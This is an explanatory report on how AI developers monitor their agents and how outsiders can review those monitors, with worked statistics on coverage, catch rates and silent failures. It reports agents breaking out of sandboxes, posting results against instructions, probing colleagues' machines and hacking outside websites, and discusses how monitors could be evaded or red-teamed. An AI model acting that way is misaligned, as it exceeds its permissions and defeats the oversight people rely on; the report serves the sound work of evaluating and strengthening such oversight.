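# Independent Review of AI Monitoring Systems and the Use of Several Monitors Together

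## What is an AI monitoring system, and who could check it?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, edit files, search the web and start other programs, often for hours without a person watching. The companies that build these models, called developers here, also use agents for their own work, including safety research and training the next model. A developer uses an AI monitoring system to track what its agents do. The system's main components are monitors, programs that read records of an agent's activity and flag whatever looks harmful or unauthorised. Most monitors are AI models themselves, because there is too much text for staff to read. The developer also needs logs for the monitors to read, rules for when a flag becomes an alarm, and people who act on the alarms.

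The worry behind monitoring is partly speculative. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes developers' concern that a model whose aims differ from theirs might use its access to sabotage research into the dangers of AI. Less sinister cases have already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had set to work on a public benchmark and told to post its results only to Slack, the chat program. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off outside networks, and then posted its results.

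### One run, from log to decision

Suppose a run like that one took place under the monitoring system described in OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

The run first produces a log of the agent's commands, their results, its messages and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought, the notes in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though OpenAI's researchers worry that changes in training could make it less reliable as evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced models. Monitors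 flagged an average of 80% of harmful runs when they had access to the reasoning, compared with 52% when they did not.

The monitors come next, and they work in stages. OpenAI's first stage uses activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. When a classifier flags something, the case goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the case is escalated. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They examine the full sequence of events as well as the single action, because a long run can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved even if each step looks acceptable.

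Monitors commonly score how serious the activity looks and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI's August post describes only the top of its scale, a likely violation of "a critical security boundary". Lower down the scale, people can disagree about severity. In July, the company gave a low severity rating to a case in which an agent explored other live machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. A stricter reviewer might have rated it higher.

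OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags activity. A highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

So in a doubtful case the run stops, which is the right default. The timing is less reassuring, because the two half-hours together give an agent about an hour between detection and pause, not counting any time before detection, and the model in the GitHub case needed an hour to find a way out.

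OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, on models at least as capable as its model Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring for all use of Astra, a newer model, with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored agents. All of this is OpenAI's own description, and its post doesn't include a figure for how much harmful activity the system misses.

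### Watching during a run and reading afterwards

GovAI uses the term "offline monitoring" for reviewing an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out. Offline monitoring can lead to a repair, tighter permissions or better training, but it cannot retrieve a file that has already left the organization.

Monitoring during a run can prevent the harm, but it slows the agent down. The strictest version holds back every action until a monitor has passed it. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a preprint on open models, timed these monitor calls on an H100, a common AI chip. One call took about 33 seconds, while the agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn. An agent that takes 200 actions would therefore spend 110 minutes waiting for the monitor. Even in its best case, the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's turn, and 41 to 64 times as much when the agent was a mixture-of-experts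 model, which activates only part of its network at each step. The researchers had some interest in making monitors look slow, because the preprint argues for a rival method that reads the agent's internal state and adds less than a tenth of a second per action. A developer with more hardware could also run monitors faster. Still, the gap is wide enough that OpenAI's staged design makes sense. It runs light detectors on every token and keeps the investigators, which need more computation, in reserve.

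After the GitHub episode and others like it, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run while it is happening. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue. The user knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but may be a biased judge because they also most want the work finished. In the August system, the safety, security and research teams decide on the most serious alarms instead. Whether that system's alarms arrive during or after a run depends partly on the run's length. An alarm that takes half an hour comes early in a run of several days, but after a ten-minute run has ended.

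### Coverage, catch rate and false alarms

Three numbers measure how well a monitoring system works. The examples below use the same imaginary month, in which a developer's agents complete 100,000 runs.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the agents' activity that the monitoring system sees at all | The system reads 95,000 of 100,000 runs: 95% |
| Catch rate | The share of harmful runs that a monitor flags; the rest are misses | The monitor flags 16 of the 20 harmful runs it reads: 80% |
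| False alarm rate | The share of harmless runs that a monitor flags | The monitor flags 950 of the 94,980 harmless runs it reads: 1% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, staff receive 966 alarms in this month, but only 16 of them, or about one in sixty, are real, because harmful runs are so rare. The developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the catch rate would tend to fall too. To reduce both false alarms and missed harmful runs, the developer needs a better monitor or better information for it to read.

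The catch rate excludes the 5,000 runs outside coverage. If harmful runs were equally common inside and outside coverage, the monitors would flag 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of all harmful runs, but they may not be equally common. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported less than 0.1% of traffic as unmonitored. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents under test for their hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on those tests, so coverage was high for one category of activity but had a gap in another. OpenAI said it had concentrated on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

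More cases drop out after the flag. Later filters may discard an alarm before anyone sees it, and a tired employee may wave it through. The share of all harmful runs that end in action is therefore a product of four terms, each a share of what survived the step before:

coverage × catch rate × share that passes the filters × share that staff recognise

With 95%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result is about 62%. A developer could truthfully advertise a catch rate of 80% for this system.

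The catch rate is also hard to measure because nobody has a list of the harmful runs that really occurred. Developers instead construct synthetic attacks, which are records containing the sort of thing a harmful agent might do, and count how many the monitors flag. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported catch rates above 80%, according to Charnock and colleagues. GovAI objects that Anthropic's figures count flags and leave out how many of the attacks were passed on to a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every run that employees flagged independently, but an outsider learns little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Both objections seem right. A catch rate measured on one set of attacks applies to real attacks only as far as the set resembles them. GovAI also wants developers to publish the time between an attack and its detection, which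 none of the three measures includes.

### The people who watch the monitors

Staff who answer alarms cannot tell from the alarms what the monitors missed, so someone has to examine the monitoring system itself. This adds a second layer of oversight, in which reviewers check the monitors that watch the AI. Developers often call the staff who answer alarms "human reviewers" too, but here those staff are part of the monitoring system, and

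reviewers examine their work as well. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside reviewers check whether the monitors see the activity that matters, whether they judge it accurately, and whether their flags reach someone in time to prevent harm.

In a first-party review, the developer examines itself. In July, for example, OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of earlier misbehaviour with the new safeguards in place, and reported that they caught considerably more of it. In a second-party review, the examiner has a direct stake in the developer's work, usually as a customer. A bank might inspect a developer's monitoring before giving the developer's agents access to its accounts. The bank has a real interest in finding faults, but it is protecting itself and may not share its findings with anyone else. In a third-party review, the examiner is neither the developer nor a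 business partner with such a stake, and usually serves people who cannot inspect the monitoring themselves.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insiders have access but lack credibility, while outsiders often have the opposite problem. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with access much like an employee's.

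Outside experts can take part in a review without making it third-party. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, uses the term to include outside experts who give a developer specialist knowledge or extra help with its own tests. The Forum says that such work focuses less on evaluating safety claims. As a check on a monitoring system, it is closer to first-party review, regardless of who pays the experts.

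METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early example of third-party review. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

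### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

People use these three words loosely, and a developer can say that outsiders "tested" its monitors whichever of the three they did. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 80% of harmful runs.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. To evaluate a monitoring system, a reviewer might run 200 synthetic attacks through the monitors and count the flags. Any doubts about the attacks would also apply to that count.

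In a red-teaming exercise, the reviewer acts as an adversary and looks for ways past the monitors. The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers the term "adversarial testing", stresses that testers try to break a safeguard rather than verify that it exists. In March 2026, a staff member of METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A single success proves that a vulnerability exists but does not show how often an agent would get past the monitors that way. A red team that finds nothing may have missed vulnerabilities because it lacked time or ideas.

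In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor of the 80% figure would want to know how the developer built its attacks, whether the monitors tested were the ones in daily use, and what happened to the flags. The auditor may well evaluate and red-team as part of this work. The public receives the auditor's opinion, and its value depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues use this to sort audits into four levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that current practice had reached only the lowest level and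 that the top two were not yet feasible.

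## Why might a developer's own checks not be enough?

If outside audits still depend heavily on what the company supplies, a developer could fairly ask what they add to its own checks. Its staff know the system better, can start sooner and have access to everything. Some arguments for outside review answer this objection better than others. Part of the case for outside review also comes from people with a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has three co-authors who work for METR, which carries out such reviews.

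### Outsiders cannot see the evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers could publish far more and still leave the public unable to judge their claims. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers can rarely tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

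Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a hard test for the argument that a developer's own checks may not be enough, because the report is so open. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it runs to 186 pages and includes several embarrassing failures that the company did not have to disclose. One passage describes filters between the monitors and the staff that cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also discarded most of the true positives.

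Even so, thezvi thinks well of the report on the assumption that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst. There is some reason to question this. Before publication, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The public therefore knows that something important is missing but cannot judge how much it matters.

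Someone outside Anthropic who had read the redacted passage could at least tell the public whether it changes the conclusion. That would be useful even if the developer is entirely honest. It doesn't show that a full audit is needed, though, because having one trusted person read the redacted material would meet much of the need for an outside check.

### Developers gain from a favourable finding

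A developer benefits from finding its own monitoring adequate, because it can then go on using and selling its models. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. This is an argument by analogy, and the record of AI developers is more mixed than the analogy suggests. For example, in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models whose aims differ from what their developers intended) from "very low" to "low", even though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that senior people at the company argued on both sides.

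The incentive is harder to rule out when the developer also writes the standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic (2026) says the change, made in May, was meant to track the threat more closely. thezvi accepts the new scenario as a reasonable main concern but objects to making it the only one. Anthropic's explanation may be right, but its models arguably met the old wording, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the change.

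Other developers have revised their rules too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They point out that when a company keeps no log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from the commitment.

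A developer's incentive to pass its own monitoring system can distort test results even when its staff are honest. Suppose a test wrongly clears a defective system one time in ten. The staff accept a pass immediately, but after a failure they suspect the test, adjust something and run it again, up to twice more. If the runs are independent, the defective system now passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The staff may sincerely believe they were fixing a bad test. A reviewer with no stake in the result could set the number of runs in advance and report them all. A disciplined developer could do the same, and a reviewer whom the developer pays has its own interest in the result. The reviewer therefore needs to be independent, which being outside the company does not guarantee.

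### A team shares its own assumptions

The people who check a system often share its builders' understanding of it, so their checks tend to go wrong wherever that understanding is wrong.

A developer's own checks can miss problems, as Anthropic's did with chain-of-thought leakage. Developers try to keep a model's reasoning out of the calculation of its reward, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever earns reward, which makes the reasoning less informative to a monitor. Anthropic found that several training runs had exposed the reasoning to that calculation anyway. thezvi quotes the company's estimates of the share of training episodes affected, which range from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The percentages are less telling than Anthropic's admission that it had believed almost all the sources of leakage were gone before it discovered more.

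The evidence on whether an outsider would have done better is limited and mixed. METR's red-teamer found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed, but Anthropic judged "none as severe as the ones we were already aware of", so its own staff had evidently searched well.

Written arguments may benefit more from an outside reader. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic might have made some of those changes anyway, but the sequence suggests that it took the review seriously enough to revise the report.

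Outside reviewers share assumptions too, especially if they trained in the same field and read the same papers. A developer that wants a different view of its system should look for reviewers from other fields, such as computer security or accident investigation.

### A monitor that is not running raises no alarm

An AI monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has nothing to detect, because neither raises an alert. Anthropic's August report contains the best-documented case of this kind of silent failure.

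Anthropic runs classifiers that should block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic never reached anyone who might review it.

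After learning of the gap, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

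That is probably right, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5. People read 92 transcripts, and they would not have seen a dangerous conversation unless the model had flagged it. Anthropic also concludes that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Such a gap can last because it may barely change the number of alarms. In the imaginary month from the previous section, monitors read 95,000 runs and staff received 966 alarms. Suppose the monitors stop working on one route into the model, which carries 1,000 of those runs. The expected total falls by about 10, to 956. But the total varies by about 31 (the square root of 966) from month to month through chance alone, so nobody looking at it would notice the drop.

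Suppose staff count the alarms from each route separately, and they expect about 10 from this route but get none. If alarms arise independently of one another, the probability of getting none by chance is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so someone should inspect the monitor. An even simpler check is to send a harmless test record, built to trigger the monitor, down every route and see whether an alarm arrives.

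A developer can run both checks without an outsider, but both need a complete list of routes. Anthropic's failure came as much from overlooking a route as from faulty engineering. Its February Risk Report, published while the gap was open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. Silent failure is therefore mainly a reason for better testing. It becomes a reason for outside review when the developer's staff have left something off the list, because a reviewer could build a second list from other sources, such as contracts or network records, and compare the two.

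A reviewer might not have caught this gap. METR examined Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026, when the gap was open, but it was studying whether agents could start rogue deployments. Its separate review of the Risk Report dealt with automated research. Neither covered contractors or biological weapons.

Outside information did expose other failures. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a credential for models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. This means of access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

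thezvi describes a second episode, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a hacking evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, dates the earliest incident to April 2026, based on the company's own account. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, about three months later and two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. Nobody can test that claim, and a congressman pressing a company for answers has reason to put it strongly. Still, in both episodes Anthropic already had the evidence and started looking only when somebody else gave it a reason to.

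### What could go wrong with outside review

Each outside reviewer is another person who could leak a list of the monitors' weaknesses, which would be valuable to an attacker. Developers have some reason to worry about outside parties in general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, notes that the incidents in its hacking tests took place in third-party environments. The company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

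However, those organisations were handling a hazardous model, whereas someone reviewing a monitoring system can do much of the review by reading logs and interviewing staff on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the review team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the developer cannot share directly. They add that companies already give financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers access to sensitive information.

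METR's pilot with four developers suggests that a review can protect confidential information and still publish its important findings. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot is less reassuring about red-teaming, because a successful red team produces the kind of secret an attacker would want.

Reviews take time, and AI systems change quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May. The report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but by the time the review came out, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which thezvi considers several release cycles more advanced. Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose slow, thorough reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They would add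 extra reviews after a major release or incident and run automated checks in between. Reviewers would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

This would reduce the delay but not the expense, because somebody has to build and run the automated checks. Internal review can also be rushed. Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to review the August report, and Anthropic published the report without addressing two of the criticisms in more detail, which it said would have been worth doing with more time.

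The shortage of qualified reviewers looks like the most serious objection to independent review in the short run. In the first months of 2026, METR ran the four-company pilot, supplied the person who red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring, and reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. It is hard to see how one organisation could do the same for every developer and keep up with each new model. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the sector quickly without losing quality among their most urgent challenges. They want a mix of commercial and non-profit auditors, an accreditation programme with several grades, and teams from different organisations that pool their skills.

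They call on AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on the quality of audits. They also urge experiments with ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These are still proposals, and training auditors takes time. For the next few years, it may be more realistic to review fewer systems properly, starting with those that could do the most harm.

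**False reassurance.** A weak review could be worse than none if people relax because of it. Suppose that 30% of monitoring systems have a serious gap. A weak review finds the gap, where there is one, 20% of the time, and a strong review finds it 80% of the time. Neither reports a gap that isn't there. The probability that a system still has a gap after a clean report is:

- weak review: (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%
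- strong review: (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%

The public has learned almost nothing from the weak review, since the figure was 30% before it. But readers may give its clean report as much weight as the strong review's. They can also trust a review too much by misjudging its scope. Anyone who heard in March 2026 that METR had examined Anthropic's monitoring, and concluded that all of it was sound, would have been wrong about the contractor platforms.

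Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They would require each report to state its scope and level of assurance. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. Auditors could start stating their scope clearly now with little effort, though this will help careful readers more than those who see only a headline.

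### What developers have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

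Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own staff check their colleagues' work. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores do not count promises of outside review, which a company could make without having internal auditors. But they are relevant to the developers' case for relying on their own checks, because most of the frameworks did not commit the company to internal audit, which is a standard check.

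The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues rated documents rather than conduct, and they warn that the two may differ. For example, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot regardless of what their frameworks had promised. Two of the scorers, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent sources of evidence. The scores date from December 2025, and at least one framework has changed considerably since then.

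That framework is Anthropic's. Anthropic says that, as of 29 April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to select reviewers, when they work and what access they get. The trust had not asked for a review of the August report, which described the contractor platforms, by the time it came out.

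## How do reviewers test a monitoring system, and what have they found?

Anthropic's policy covers how to choose a reviewer and what access to give them, but there is no settled method yet for the review itself. METR describes its pilot with four developers as a process with "no established template".

Two proposals come close to a template. GovAI lists the figures that developers should report so that outsiders can judge their offline monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for an embedded evaluator to test. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they are trusted. The third claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive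 behaviour. Apollo has announced a pilot of such an evaluation with OpenAI, so it is proposing work that it hopes to do.

A full review would first establish which activity the monitors cover, because the later results apply only to that activity. It would then stage some misbehaviour and count how much the monitors catch, re-read a sample of runs that no monitor flagged, and check what staff did about alarms.

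### Establishing coverage

The reviewer calculates coverage by dividing the amount of work the monitoring system read by the total amount the model did. The first figure comes from the monitoring system's records. The second must come from the servers that run the model, which record it because the company has to plan and pay for its computing. A developer that takes both figures from its monitoring logs will always get 100%, because activity that never reached the logs is missing from both.

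Coverage also depends on the unit used to measure it. In the imaginary month used earlier, monitors read 95,000 of 100,000 runs. If the runs they read average 20 actions each and the 5,000 unread runs average 200, the monitors read 1.9 million of 2.9 million actions. Coverage is then 95% by runs but only 66% by actions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) uses a third unit, agents' inference (the computation a trained model does as it works), which gives long runs more weight than a count of runs would.

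GovAI asks for a separate figure for each type of deployment because an average can hide a gap. The same 95%, for example, could consist of 99.9% of 90,000 coding runs and 51% of 10,000 test runs. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in its hacking tests.

### Staging misbehaviour

To measure the catch rate, the reviewer needs a set of runs known to be harmful. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

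Recorded incidents are real, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, which is probably easier to catch. A reviewer can simulate as many incidents as the budget allows, including kinds nobody has seen before, but monitors may detect these easily because they look artificial. It makes sense to use both and report the results separately.

If a reviewer stages 100 cases and the monitors catch them all, the true miss rate may still be above zero. Monitors that miss 1% of such cases would catch all 100 more than a third of the time.

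To find the highest miss rate that fits the result, call the true miss rate *m*. The monitors catch any one case with probability 1 − *m*, and if the cases are independent, they catch all 100 with probability (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives:

(1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it were any higher, a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases with no misses.

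| Staged cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A monitor with a 3% miss rate would miss about seven harmful runs a year if there were 20 a month. Whether a developer can accept that depends on what the agents were doing in those runs.

The calculation assumes the cases are independent, but staged cases often aren't. A good scenario takes effort to write, so a reviewer may write five and produce 20 variants of each. If the monitors tend to catch or miss all the variants of a scenario together, the test has only about five independent cases, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A report that gives the number of cases without the number of distinct scenarios could be badly misleading.

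When the monitors miss some cases, their true catch rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate. If they catch 80 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%. If a rival developer's monitors caught 85 of 100 in a similar test, that would not show that its system was better.

None of these limits allows for unrealistic cases: three thousand clumsy attacks can show only that the monitors catch clumsy attacks.

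### Re-reading what the monitors passed

Staged cases test only for misbehaviour that the reviewer thought of. To find other kinds, someone has to read runs that the monitors passed as harmless, and there are usually far too many of these to read.

Suppose one unflagged run in 100,000 is harmful, and the reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one harmful run is:

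1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

Reading 10,000 runs at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work, with a 10% chance of finding a harmful run. In a three-week visit, one person could read about 1,440 runs, with a 1.4% chance of finding a harmful one. Both chances would be lower if the reader might not recognise a harmful run on seeing it.

Even a large sample with no harmful runs can also leave the catch rate very uncertain. In the imaginary month, the monitors flagged 16 harmful runs and left 94,034 runs unflagged. If a reviewer reads 10,000 of the unflagged runs and finds nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 harmful runs in every 10,000, or about 28 in all. The monitors might then have caught only 16 of 44 harmful runs, or 36%. After five months of reading, the reviewer still could not rule out that the monitors miss most harmful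 runs.

The reviewer can improve the odds by reading the unflagged runs with the highest scores. Monitors usually give each run a score, and a run just below the threshold for flagging is more suspicious than one near zero. If half of the harmful runs that the monitors miss are in the top-scoring tenth of the unflagged runs, reading that tenth would find the one harmful run in 100,000 half the time. This approach won't find misbehaviour that the monitor scored near zero, so part of the sample should still be random.

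Reviewers can also have an AI model re-read everything, as Anthropic did with the messages from its contractor platforms. That solves the problem of volume, but the model is then another monitor with its own miss rate.

Re-reading a random sample of unflagged runs works much better for finding lesser misconduct, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or misreporting its results, than for finding a catastrophe. If lesser misconduct occurs in one unflagged run in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten examples, and the reviewer may learn from their causes where to look for something worse. Finding such examples seems a better reason to re-read runs than the hope of catching a catastrophe by chance.

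### Following the alarms

The last step is to trace what happened after a flag. For each alarm in a sample, the reviewer records when the agent acted, when the monitor flagged it, when a person opened the case and when someone responded. GovAI asks developers to report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that staff then escalate. A reviewer can measure both by staging cases in the live system without telling the staff on duty which alarms are tests. If 100 staged cases produce 80 flags, 72 alarms that reach a person and 65 correct decisions, then the monitors missed 20 cases, the filters removed 8 and the staff misjudged 7.

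A correct decision can still come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of delay, neither of which faster monitors would fix. The signal may wait in a queue or get lost before it reaches the person who needs it, or that person may see the danger at once but have to go through a slow procedure before acting.

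The reviewer should ask for the longest delays as well as the median. If staff answer nine alarms in ten minutes each and leave the tenth unanswered over a weekend, the median delay is still ten minutes.

Rechecking staff decisions on flagged activity may be the one step that a small team can carry out almost completely. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week. At five minutes each, a reviewer could recheck a year's worth, about 1,560, in a little over three weeks of full-time work. The reviewer should judge each summary before seeing what the staff decided, since it is easy to agree with an existing decision.

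### Three weeks inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The two best-known exercises on developers' monitors covered parts of this procedure. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed one of them, which METR carried out at the company over three weeks in March 2026. The METR researcher had access to Anthropic's internal systems and played a hostile AI agent.

One reviewer from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Rein and Kaufman wanted to estimate its coverage and find out whether agents could, in principle, disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring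 system in pilot review*, they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published a broad summary on 22 October.

Both exercises found weaknesses that were new to the companies, and OpenAI says it has since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. An outsider could check them by repeating the original tests and trying variations, because a fix may stop one attack without removing the cause.

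METR's overall conclusion about Anthropic was fairly reassuring. It concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to defeat the monitors. METR's researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and METR judges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. An AI agent, by contrast, does much of its planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can see it.

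The conclusion depends on the agent having to plan in words. METR has a good argument that it had to, because the design of these companies' most capable models prevents them from carrying out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. That does not rule out unintentional training, and Anthropic later found that its training had exposed more of the reasoning to the reward calculation than it had thought. The conclusion also applies only where a monitor reads the reasoning. I expect it to weaken if developers adopt models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

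Neither exercise could produce an overall catch rate. A red-teamer looks for the attacks most likely to work, drops unpromising ones early and may keep adjusting an attack until it succeeds. If three of five finished attacks get past the monitors, 40% is not the overall catch rate, because the five attacks are not a random sample of what agents do. A developer can still fix the weaknesses the attacks reveal without knowing that rate.

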